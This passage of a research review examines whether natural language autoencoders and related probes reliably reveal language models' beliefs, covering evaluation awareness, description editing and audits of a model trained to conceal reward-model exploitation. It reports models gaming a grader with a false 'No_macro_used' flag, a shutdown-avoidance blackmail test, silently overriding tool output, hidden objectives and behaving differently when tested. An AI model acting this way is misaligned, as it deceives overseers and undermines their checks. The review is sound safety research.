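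The experiment used one model, and the check only searches for matching strings. Because the score is a percentage, a verbalizer can also improve it by naming fewer things. The larger worry is that such a reward trains the verbalizer to recover the input, which brings an NLA closer to text inversion. It also can't help with claims about the target's own reasoning, because no text can confirm them. Lek and colleagues considered supervision from the source text but decided against it for a similar reason, that it would draw descriptions away from what only the activation contains.

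### Training the target model instead

Dingeto recommends changing the target model. Two attempts to fix the verbalizer by rewarding grounded claims raised the reward but did not make more claims grounded, because the verbalizer learned to merge and repackage its sentences. But training the target to bring its activations closer to their reconstructions was worse, because it erased information that a probe could previously read.

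The method that worked, called RECAP, attaches small linear classifiers to a layer of the target while the target is still training. Each classifier predicts something known about the text, such as whether a certain word has just occurred, and the target trains on both tasks at once:

loss = ordinary language-modelling loss + w · classifier loss

The number w sets how much the second task counts. This task trains the target to keep the chosen information in a form that is easy to read. Dingeto calls this decodability supervision, and checks the result with new probes because the target and the classifiers used in training might have developed an encoding that only those classifiers can read.

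In the toy setting, new NLAs trained on such a target described the chosen details correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. Results were more modest for Pythia-160M, a small language model, where the chosen information was which of 64 content words were present. Of the words a new NLA stated, 44% were correct, compared with 6% for an NLA on an ordinary copy of the model. The new NLA also found 29% of the words that were present, compared with 7% for the ordinary one. Many of the remaining errors still helped reconstruction, so the codes had not disappeared.

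The target's language-modelling loss rose by 0.010 for 64 words, which is within noise, and by 0.14 to 0.20 for 512 words. The information also faded within a few hundred steps of further fine-tuning unless the classifiers stayed in use.

A linear probe could recover the chosen words much more reliably than the NLA could state them. It separated the NLA's true claims from its false ones with an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 for a probe on the ordinary model. Dingeto then simulated an adversary who replaces a true word in a description with a false one, choosing the replacement that keeps the reconstruction score as high as possible. This removed about 87% of the drop in score that the false word would otherwise cause. The probe still detected the false words with an AUROC of 0.95, while a probe on the ordinary model did no better than chance.

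These results apply only to information that someone chose before training. On words outside the chosen set, the probe did no better than on an ordinary model. RECAP can therefore make an NLA's claims checkable, but it brings back the main limitation of classifier probes, that someone must decide in advance what to look for. The developer also has to build RECAP into the model, which an outside auditor cannot do. The target model also seems to make little use of the information, since its behaviour hardly changed when Dingeto patched the activations that held the chosen words.

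## How can a claim about a model's beliefs be checked?

In one training transcript, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway, and at the top of the script it set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the NLA described the variable as a trick to mislead a grader, although the model's output never mentioned a grader. Anyone can check that the script contains a macro, but no record shows whether the model meant to mislead anyone.

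Claims that a model suspects a test raise the same difficulty. Researchers call this suspicion *evaluation awareness*, and they want to detect it because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use. What the model writes is a poor guide to whether it suspects a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK government's AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified tests much more often than Opus 4.5 (45.5% against 12.5%), but it mentioned being tested less often without being asked (2.3% against 11.0%).

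Verbalizers often make false claims even about the input, so researchers check their reports about beliefs indirectly. They change something that should affect the belief and see whether the descriptions change, edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes, or look for the same belief with a different method. Donnelly and colleagues instead trained a model to mark its answer whenever it believes a prompt is a test.

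### Changing what the model should believe

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 on seven alignment tests and nine capability tests. They compared these with transcripts of real use, including coding sessions inside Anthropic and conversations that users had allowed the company to train on. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. A language model then graded each description for signs of evaluation awareness. They counted a transcript as showing evaluation awareness if at least one description was graded positive.

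The grader had to distinguish references to a test from remarks about the format of a task. "Consistent with swebench task format" counted as awareness because SWE-bench is a programming benchmark, but a remark about an Indian chemistry exam format did not. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and found 97% agreement with the grader. The grader therefore applies their rule well, but the rule is debatable because a model could recognise that a problem comes from SWE-bench without concluding that it is being tested.

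Of the 50 coding transcripts, two counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers took this 4% as an approximate noise floor. Awareness measured by the NLA exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 tests, and on seven of those the model never stated any suspicion. Anthropic reports 26% for SWE-bench Verified, 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, and less than 1% for ordinary conversations on claude.ai. The higher figures are clearly above the noise floor, but those near 5% are not, because two positives out of 50 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%.

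The researchers then tried to change the model's belief in two ways. In the first, they steered the model by adding a vector to its activations at every layer. The vector was the difference between the model's activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested and on a matched control prompt, scaled to a tenth of the average length of an activation at the middle layer. On all six tests they tried, steering towards awareness raised the NLA's measure and steering away from awareness lowered it. These included two multiple-choice tests on which the model never mentioned being tested.

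The increase is not strong evidence, because the researchers added a vector representing testing to the same layer that the NLA reads. An NLA that can describe an injected concept would produce more descriptions of awareness even if it had never detected a real suspicion. The decrease is more informative because it suggests the descriptions of unsteered activations depended on something in the same direction.

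In the second manipulation, Claude rewrote the user prompts of eleven tests to make them more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. Measured awareness stayed the same or fell on all eleven tests, though several of the differences were within noise, and awareness was already low on some tests.

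#### Direction and calibration

These results show that the NLA's measure moves in the right direction. They do not show that it is calibrated, so a reading of 20% does not mean that the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time. The percentage depends heavily on the decision to count a transcript if any of its 50 descriptions is positive. If each description had an independent chance p of being positive, then

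share of transcripts counted as aware = 1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

If p is one in a thousand, the share is already 4.9%. The 26% for SWE-bench Verified would correspond to only about 0.6% of descriptions. This calculation treats neighbouring descriptions as independent, which they are not really, but it shows how much the figure would change if the researchers sampled 10 tokens or 500. They recommend using the figure only to compare tests or conditions.

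In the blackmail test, where Claude could threaten an engineer to avoid being shut down, the NLA's measure of suspicion was lower than the rate at which the model stated its suspicion. This was the only test where the stated rate exceeded 5% of transcripts. Sampling partly explains the gap, because the responses run to thousands of tokens and any statement of suspicion takes up only a small part of a response. If that part made up 1% of the response, 50 random tokens would miss it about 60% of the time.

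Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked at tokens right next to the stated suspicion, and the descriptions there did not mention it either, so sampling does not explain everything. The transcript's evidence of a suspicion is strongest in these cases, so the failure suggests that the NLA can miss suspicions elsewhere too. A low reading is therefore not good evidence that a model has no suspicion.

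#### A belief or a reaction to the format?

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* accepts that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but argues that none of the manipulations shows this state to be a belief. A state that represented how artificial a prompt is, or whether the prompt is formatted like a benchmark, would respond the same way. The objection is strongest for the realism edits, since they change a prompt's format and apparent purpose at the same time.

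Simpler tools have the same problem. For *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built linear probes for six open models from 16 pairs of short prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". Each probe separated real conversations from test questions with an AUROC above 0.7 at its best layer. But a prompt's score on the probe barely predicted whether the model would mention being tested. The correlation stayed below 0.19 at every layer, and for four of the six models the highest correlation was no better than a random direction's.

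Stated awareness varied little in this comparison, since at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed none. Steering along the probe's direction raised stated awareness by 0.2 to 1.5 points, on a scale from 0 to 3, in the models that were steered. The direction can therefore influence what a model writes about being tested, even though a prompt's position along it poorly predicts what the model will write. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

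Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to prefer an NLA over the simpler method of asking the model afterwards whether it was being tested. A deceptive model may lie, and a model that rereads the whole transcript may combine clues it had not combined while responding. They speculate that a verbalizer is less able to make such inferences because it receives only one activation. They may be right, but verbalizers do make some inferences from single activations, such as guessing a person's country from a name.

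### Editing the description

If a description is right about a plan or a belief, then changing that part of the activation should change what the model does. An NLA makes this fairly easy to test because its reconstructor can turn any text into an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edit the description d, reconstruct both versions and take the difference:

Δ = R(edited d) − R(original d)

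They then add this difference to the original activation h, scaled relative to the length of h:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength. Whatever the two descriptions have in common should largely cancel, so Δ mostly represents the edit.

#### Rabbit to mouse

In the researchers' first example, Opus 4.6 completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", normally ending the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's description at the line break already mentions a rabbit, which suggests that the model plans its rhyme before starting the line. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description, then steered the model with the resulting difference, only at the line break.

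At strengths of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the reconstruction from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained on the layer where earlier research had located the planning. A failed edit therefore does not refute the description, because the NLA may simply have been trained on the wrong layer.

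The rhyme experiment also has a simple alternative explanation. The edited description contains the word "mouse" many times, so the vector may just make the model more likely to write "mouse", whether or not it had a plan.

#### Reward to penalty

A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asks Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contains a reward function that gives 0.2 for an even number and nothing for an odd one. With this prompt, the model almost always gives an even number and never mentions the reward, whereas without it the model always gives an odd number. The NLA's descriptions do mention that even numbers earn a reward.

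The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of the last character of the reward function. They averaged the difference vectors from five descriptions, added the average at that token, and repeated the procedure ten times with new descriptions. The model gave odd numbers more often than with a random vector, and all its answers were numbers. The edit doesn't mention odd numbers, so it can't have worked by promoting a particular answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captures what the model believes about the situation before it chooses a number.

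*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* offers a weaker interpretation, that the model may respond to the vector just as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers lose points. The state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output, and the same vector would affect any of them. The result also doesn't show that the vector turned the reward into a penalty. The user asked for an odd number, and the model gives one when there is no reward, so a vector that merely erased the reward would have the same effect. Testing a random vector does not rule this out, because a random vector would not be expected to erase the reward.

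How often the model gives even numbers also depends on the size of the reward and on small details of the prompt. The researchers could not reproduce the effect through Anthropic's public interface.

#### Edits on a larger scale

Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, ran a similar test with better controls on a small NLA for Qwen3-1.7B. When this model solves maths problems, it often interrupts its derivation with a paragraph that starts with "Wait" or another expression of doubt. The last paragraph of the NLA's description usually predicts what comes next. Vitenko replaced that paragraph with a prediction either that the model would double-check its work or that it would continue the derivation, then injected the resulting vectors into the activation between two paragraphs, once, at a strength of 0.25.

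The table shows how often the next paragraph began with doubt. It covers 200 places where the model had originally continued normally and 200 where it had originally written "Wait".

| Vector added | Before an ordinary paragraph | Before a "Wait" paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| From the edit that predicts doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| From the edit that predicts continuation | 6.5% | 74.2% |
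| Random, same length | 6.5% | 94.1% |

Each edit moved the model in the direction its text described, and the random vector had little effect. The strength was kept low because at higher strengths even the control edits suppressed doubt.

Vitenko averaged the vectors from 35 doubt edits, all from one solution, and added the result repeatedly while the model solved other problems. This did not measurably change the number of doubtful paragraphs. The corresponding average for continuation did change it, and adding its reverse raised the count from 28.7 to 53.2 per solution at the lowest strength. All 35 doubt edits came from places where the model was already about to express doubt, so there may have been little for them to add.

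#### What a successful edit proves

A successful edit is evidence that the edited words correspond to a direction that influences the model's behaviour. It is very little evidence for the rest of the description, because the unedited parts largely cancel when one reconstruction is subtracted from the other. In the rhyme experiment, the edit worked even though the description also quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. In the reward experiment, the descriptions also suggested that the model suspected an alignment test, but changing "reward" to "penalty" does not check that claim.

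The edit could succeed even if the original description were wrong, because the reconstructor accepts any text, including text written by hand, and may produce a useful steering vector from it. Vitenko raises this as an untested possibility. If it is true, the verbalizer might not be needed. To support the description, researchers would have to show that editing it works better than editing a description of some other activation.

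*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* suggests applying the method to one clause at a time. If editing a clause does not change the reconstruction, the reconstruction score does not support that clause, and readers should treat it as unverified. If the reconstruction does change, researchers can use the difference to steer the model. This is sensible for claims about rhymes and rewards, where it is clear what the model should do after the edit. It is harder to apply to a claim that the model suspects it is being tested, because someone would first have to know how the model behaves without the suspicion, which is often what auditors are trying to find out.

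### Confirming a claim with another method

The audit of Opus 4.6 found cases where the model ignored a tool's output. In one, the user asked for a calculation whose answer is 491 and told the model to run code. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, although its system prompt included an instruction to report results accurately.

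The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then used that stored answer. They also mentioned deception and an awareness that something was incorrect, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded from this timing that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive the user.

The explanation was checked with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature contributed to a particular output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model was still reading the problem. The model's answer drew on both this early result and the tool's output, but more strongly on the early result.

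This is good evidence for the claim about where 491 came from, because the graph does not depend on the NLA's text and could have contradicted it. But the graph only covers the two candidate answers, so it does not test whether the model planned to deceive the user. That conclusion still depends on which tokens the NLA's references to deception appeared at. The training data behind the replies in Russian was limited as evidence in the same way.

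Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using an NLA to suggest hypotheses and slower methods to test them. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, this advice works for ordinary behaviour but fails where auditors need it most, because there is no independent record of a production model's hidden goals or suspicions. This somewhat overstates the problem, since steering and attribution graphs can still show whether a state affects behaviour, though they can't show that "suspicion" is the right word for it.

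### Models whose state is known

Some claims about a model's processing can be checked against a known truth. For example, researchers can determine whether a hint caused an answer by running the model again without the hint, as Bazzani and Mossing did. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* used the same check on Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B. A linear probe could detect from the activations whether the hint had mattered, but the NLAs' descriptions never mentioned it. Monitors that read the descriptions, or an activation oracle's answers, recovered little of the information.

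Rerunning the model in this way shows what caused an answer but not what the model suspected. Donnelly and colleagues therefore built a model organism from Qwen3.5-27B that puts the sign § in its answer when it believes a prompt is a test. They first trained it on 164,470 synthetic documents about a fictional company, Guild AI, whose X100 models add this sign whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it on edited examples to stop it from discussing tests or the sign in its reasoning.

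When its system prompt identified it as an X100 model, the model used the sign on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test, and on 14.8% of real user conversations. Adding a statement that this was not an evaluation reduced the MMLU rate to 0.1%, and the rate fell below 1% on every other data set in the comparison. The questions stayed the same, so the sign does not depend on their format alone. This is a cleaner manipulation than the realism edits, although it depends on the model accepting the claims in its system prompt.

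Donnelly and colleagues then gave an activation oracle the organism's activations from before the sign appeared. They asked it, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?", and measured which answer it favoured. The oracle had been trained on the original Qwen model, so its training contained no information about the sign. The table compares its AUROC with those of the best linear probe and the best version of the Jacobian lens, all using the token just before the organism starts to reason.

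| Data set | Activation oracle | Linear probe | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.562 | 0.794 | 0.821 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.716 | 0.850 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with added test cues) | 0.702 | 0.512 | 0.657 |
| Triggers (harmful tasks with hints of a test) | 0.517 | 0.527 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.632 | 0.661 | 0.717 |

Guessing would give 0.5, so none of the three methods is reliable, and the oracle has the lowest median. Even these figures are optimistic, because the researchers chose the best token position and version of each method after seeing the results. The BBH row is also suspect because prompts in that data set begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973.

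Oracle training seems to have added little. The same Qwen model without this training scored 0.362 with the question and layer that worked best for the oracle, but 0.580 with its own best combination. Reading activations from later in the reasoning or from the answer did not help the oracle. Donnelly and colleagues did not test an NLA.

The sign is a trained habit that the organism doesn't always follow, so it isn't a direct record of what the model believes. In a test where the model acts as an agent inside a company, the organism used the sign in only 0.4% of cases, even when its system prompt stated that it was being evaluated. The sign appeared mostly on prompts where the original Qwen model would remark that the question looked like a test item. It was slightly less common where the original model suspected that the user was trying to test it, which is the suspicion that matters in a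 case like the blackmail test. Some of the oracle's errors may therefore be errors in the label.

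## Do the descriptions help an investigator?

To test whether descriptions help, researchers give one investigator the probe, withhold it from another, and compare how often each reaches the right conclusion. They call the difference *uplift*. This is measured separately from accuracy because a true description doesn't help if it only repeats the transcript, and a partly false one can still point to something nobody had considered.

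Two studies in 2026 measured how much NLAs help an investigator, with different results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent investigate a model with a hidden motive, and the agent succeeded at least four times as often with an NLA as without one. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked agents to predict how an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour, and an NLA did not help. This negative result comes from people who helped build the tools. Ong, Kantamneni and Marks worked on both studies, and Karvonen led the original work on activation oracles.

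### An audit with a known answer

The audited model is a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers built for an earlier auditing exercise. Its secret concerns reward models, which score a language model's responses during reinforcement learning. Reward models make systematic mistakes that a language model can learn to exploit. The researchers trained the audited model in two stages.

1. The researchers trained the model on a corpus that included synthetic documents about a scientific paper that does not exist. The paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford, lists 52 preferences that all reward models share. They range from a liking for chocolate in recipes to an aversion to telling people to see a doctor.
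2. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

The finished model adds chocolate to recipes, asks for tips and breaks coding conventions. The auditor must find the objective behind all these habits.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it lacked knowledge of the original exercise. It could always talk to the target. Depending on the condition, it could also search the target's training data, look up SAE features or read NLA descriptions. It then submitted a report, which Claude Opus 4.6 graded against a fixed rubric.

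To win, the agent's report had to establish that the target knew its odd habits were documented biases of reward models, not just list the habits. The agent could do this by naming the Oxford study, by finding the training documents, or by showing that the target's internals represented its behaviour as reward-model bias. The researchers added the last option because an earlier grader gave too little credit to evidence from internals. Under that option, an NLA description can itself count as the proof. That is fair when everyone already knows the description is right, but an auditor of a real model would still have to rule out a confabulation.

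The table shows the win rates Anthropic gives for audits without training data and, for the other conditions, the pattern Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report.

| Data the agent could search | Without an NLA | Effect of adding an NLA | Effect of adding an SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Under 3% | Raises wins to 12–15% | No reliable gain |
| Pretraining data only | Search does well alone | No gain | No reliable gain |
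| All training data | Worse than with pretraining data only | Raises wins | No reliable gain |

An agent with an NLA but no training data succeeded at most 15% of the time. Still, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had not reliably seen any earlier tool succeed under these conditions.

A simple search worked well in the middle row, where the agent had only the pretraining data. The agent often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once, and the NLA was nearly a distraction. When the agent also had data from the later stages, it mostly searched there, apparently because it expected misalignment to come from late training. Some of the NLA's benefit in the last row may therefore come from correcting a poor search strategy, and better instructions might have corrected it too.

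In a typical win without training data, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe and ran the NLA across the response. Some descriptions referred to the behaviour as an instance of "known reward model biases", most often at the token that opens the assistant's turn. The NLA mainly helped the agent connect a habit it had already seen to the idea of reward-model bias. It did not significantly increase the number of habits the agent found.

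The SAE had features for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that links them. In the earlier exercise, agents had succeeded with an SAE whose training data included the Oxford documents and failed with one whose data did not. This suggested that the successful SAE may have worked only as an elaborate way to search the training data. In the new audit, both the SAE and the NLA learned from generic text without those documents.

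### Whose knowledge was it?

The NLA still had an advantage in this comparison. Its verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already encoded information about the Oxford study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this and interpret the result as NLA training bringing out knowledge the audited model already had.

If a description of an activation from a chocolate recipe mentions reward-model bias, the activation may encode that idea, or it may encode only an assistant adding chocolate to a recipe. In the second case, the verbalizer may supply the connection itself, having learned from the same documents. Li and colleagues showed that a verbalizer can add information in this way. Theirs gave correct facts about invented people from the activations of a model that had never learned those facts.

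Differences between layers offer some evidence for the first explanation. The successful NLA described activations from just before the model's midpoint. NLAs for a layer two thirds of the way up often mentioned the target's specific biases but never reward models, and earlier work had also found no features for reward-model bias at later layers. A verbalizer that merely associated chocolate with the Oxford study should have made the same association at the later layer. The successful NLA also used reward-model terms on generic prompts such as "What is your hidden goal?", which contain no recipe to trigger the association.

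This is not conclusive. NLAs for different layers are trained separately, and the number of such mentions spiked halfway through training for reasons the researchers do not understand. Running the same NLA on activations from the ordinary Haiku 3.5 would show how much the verbalizer adds by itself.

An auditor may not care which explanation is right. If the verbalizer names a study that appears nowhere in the NLA's own training data, it must have inherited that knowledge from the audited model. The audit is therefore good evidence of what the model's weights contain, but weaker evidence that the model used this knowledge while writing the recipe.

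A bigger practical problem is that the finding depends on which layer is examined. The researchers knew where to look because earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias just before the model's midpoint. The finding disappears at the layer they used for most of their other work on Claude models, so someone auditing an unfamiliar model at that layer would have learned about the chocolate but not the motive. Anthropic calls the exercise a toy model of misalignment and interprets the results cautiously.

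### Predicting the effect of an edit

Ordinary behaviour has no planted secret to check an explanation against. One solution is to see whether the explanation helps someone predict what the model would do if its input were different. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, have a predictor guess a model's answer to a new question with and without an explanation of an earlier answer. The measure is

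uplift = prediction score with the explanation − prediction score without it

The experiment used 1,204 pairs of reading-comprehension questions and three target models. A fixed template quoting the sentence that had most influenced the earlier answer improved the predictor's exact-match accuracy by 10 to 17 percentage points. When a language model rewrote the selected evidence as more fluent prose, the gain was only about 2 points. Readability, one of the main attractions of natural-language probes, evidently does not make an explanation useful.

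Karvonen and colleagues apply the same idea to behaviour that nobody planted. Their automated pipeline, CHIVE, works as follows for the evaluation data.

1. The target model gives 30 responses to each of 4,714 prompts, mostly from real conversations between users and chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour. The behaviour must occur in at least 30% of responses.
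3. An agent looks for the cause by editing the prompt in roughly 10 to 15 ways. It collects 30 new responses for each edit, and a separate model counts how many show the behaviour.
4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and weakly supported cases drop out.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by its first input, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and misstated it in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the inputs a and b, only 1 of 30 responses had the error, so the original names had caused it.

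The agent's written explanation may still be partly wrong, so Karvonen and colleagues score predictors only on the measured outcomes. Each test item is a claim that a particular edit changes the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They count the claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and leave out changes in between. The gap is needed because each rate is estimated from only 30 responses. The standard error of a single rate can be as large as 9 points, and that of the difference between two rates can be about 13.

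The predictor sees the transcript, the behaviour, its original rate and a description of the edit, and gives the probability that the claim is true. Some predictors can also use one tool up to five times:

- With the activation oracle, they choose a stretch of the transcript and ask a question about its activations.
- With the NLA, they receive descriptions for up to 32 tokens per call.
- With the SAE, they receive the 15 most active features, with labels, for up to 32 tokens per call.

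Predictors may not edit the prompt or steer the model, because that would amount to running the experiment. The table shows the AUROC of three predictors on 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

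None of the nine combinations beat the transcript alone, and the NLA made Gemini perform much worse. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B, with and without step-by-step reasoning. It did not help to use more calls or more tokens, or to give the predictor descriptions of every token in short transcripts. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, but this brought no improvement.

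A null result would mean little if the transcript-only predictor were already as good as possible, but there seems to be some room for improvement. After training on tens of thousands of claims about their own behaviour, two Qwen models matched Opus 4.8 on the filtered claims. On the full set, which includes behaviour with vaguer causes, they beat it by 0.015 and 0.033. In a separate experiment, a model trained on claims about a second model predicted the second model's behaviour as well as the second model itself did after the same training. The improvement therefore seems to come from learning the target model's habits, and there is no sign that a model's access to its own internals helps.

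### Why the tools did not help

The predictors did use the tools' output. The NLA changed Opus's yes-or-no verdict on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, and more than 80% of these changes were to "no effect". Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on the true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on the false ones, so the two shifts roughly cancelled out.

According to Karvonen and colleagues, the descriptions almost always mention both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever state that one causes the other. Their judge searched the descriptions that predictors had requested for 479 true claims and found such a statement for only three claims (0.6%). Searching the descriptions of every token raised the figure to 1.2%.

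Weaker hints were more common. At least one description supported the proposed link for 47% of the true claims, but also for 30% of the false ones. Adding these hints to the transcript-only prediction improved its AUROC by 0.001.

A gap in the descriptions can mislead a predictor or help it by luck. In one case, Gemma recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The NLA's descriptions never mentioned the difference between models that generate text and models that don't. The predictor correctly concluded that reminding Gemma that a chatbot must reply in natural language would change nothing.

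In another case, a user asked about streamers' goals on the video site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma entered "xqc". It had copied the name from a default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions mentioned generating examples of famous streamers. Because xqc is a famous streamer, the predictor lowered its probability from 0.56 to 0.32 that changing the default would matter. But changing the default eliminated the behaviour.

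Karvonen and colleagues leave open whether the causal link is missing from the activations or only from the tools' descriptions. Sood's *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence* offers some evidence for the second possibility, from two of the smaller released NLAs. Sood asked the target models survey questions twice, once plainly and once with pressure towards one option, such as a remark that most people had chosen it. Sood then applied a simple classifier to the words in the NLA's description. Its AUROC was at least 0.98 for identifying the model's answer, 0.81 to 0.92 for the direction of the pressure where this could be measured, and only about 0.6 for whether the pressure had changed the answer.

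A linear probe on the same activations did better at this last task. With the remark about most people, the probe scored 0.859 on Qwen and the description scored 0.577. The gap was much smaller when the pressure came from a user's stated opinion. The work on hints described earlier also found that a probe could detect an influence that the NLA never mentioned.

Sood blames the training objective. On a related data set, adding a true sentence about whether the pressure had worked helped the reconstructor no more than a false one, so training would not reward the verbalizer for including the true one. But the reconstructor's training data probably contained few sentences of this kind, and it may not have learned to use them.

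### Why the two studies disagree

The audit looked for something planted in the model. Karvonen and colleagues argue that narrow fine-tuning makes a model's descriptions mention things unrelated to the conversation. An auditor can succeed just by noting any concept that appears in the descriptions but not in the text. This method does not work for ordinary behaviour, because the cause is usually some feature of the prompt.

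How easy a planted secret is to find also depends on how researchers planted it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tests whether standard methods make it unrealistically easy. The researchers used several methods to give one-billion-parameter models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. An investigator with an activation oracle identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average. The rate was 16.3% for models that had picked up the quirk by imitating another model's outputs, and 10.8% when the researchers had worked the quirk into the model's normal preference training, which is closer to how a real fault might arise.

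These models are tiny, and the oracle had the easier task of describing how their activations differed from those of the original model. But *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect with 56 models that each hide one of 14 concerning behaviours. Models that learned their behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from demonstrations. The reward-model organism learned about the Oxford study from synthetic documents. The most effective tools in *AuditBench* used other models to write varied prompts for the model being audited.

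The audit also required information that the transcript did not contain. Nothing in a chocolate recipe points to a study of reward models, so someone reading only the transcript had almost no chance of making the connection. In CHIVE, the predictor can see the decisive feature from the start, and the hard part is recognising that it matters. A tool that mostly describes what the model has read and what it is about to write adds little there. The activation oracles that performed poorly on safety-relevant tasks had a similar weakness.

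Karvonen and colleagues suspect that some of the NLA's published discoveries depended on the NLA less than they seemed to. They described four behaviours from the NLA case studies to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, which were trained before the NLA paper appeared, and asked for the five most likely causes, ten times for each behaviour. In every case, the cause found with the NLA was among the first three guesses in at least six of the ten attempts. For the replies in Russian, Opus 4.1 listed faulty training data first in nine attempts and Opus 4.5 in three. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. If likely causes are this easy to guess, though, the harder job is choosing between them, which CHIVE tests.

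The last difference is the kind of claim that counted as success. To win the audit, an agent had to show that the target represented its habits as reward-model biases, but not that the target would stop adding chocolate without that representation. NLA descriptions are well suited to claims about what a model represents. Success on CHIVE requires saying what would happen if something changed, which the descriptions almost never address.

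### The case for continued use

Anthropic uses these tools in system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. Karvonen and colleagues defend this use. They argue that most behaviour in CHIVE is simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story, and that more sophisticated behaviour may have clearer representations for a tool to find. System cards also tend to include claims that a model believed or knew something, and to rely on unusually specific descriptions, which may contain more information than typical ones. Their main argument is that the tools provide evidence about internal states that no other method can obtain.

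In a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one of the researchers says that CHIVE is a fair test and that the result is a reason to think less of the tools. However, the researcher adds that CHIVE does not test the strongest case for the tools, which is their use on questions that experiments on prompts can hardly answer. For example, it is very difficult to write a convincing scenario in which a model could kill someone, so researchers cannot easily find out whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test.

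The argument is reasonable, but it gives no reason to trust the tools' answers in those cases, because nobody can check them. Karvonen and colleagues concede that failure on simple, checkable behaviour is not encouraging for harder cases. They conclude that their results neither validate nor invalidate the use of the tools in system cards.

Karvonen and colleagues also point out that a claim about what a model believes often implies a claim about what caused its behavior. One system card reported that "the model viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". This is reassuring only if the model would not have used the bypass had it seen it as illegitimate, and a description of its activations offers little evidence of that. They advise treating such causal claims as suggestive and, ideally, testing them by changing the prompt or the activations. They add that most case studies in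 system cards do not show what a reader could have concluded from the transcript alone, so it is hard to tell how much the tool contributed.

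## How should a probe be tested before anyone relies on it?

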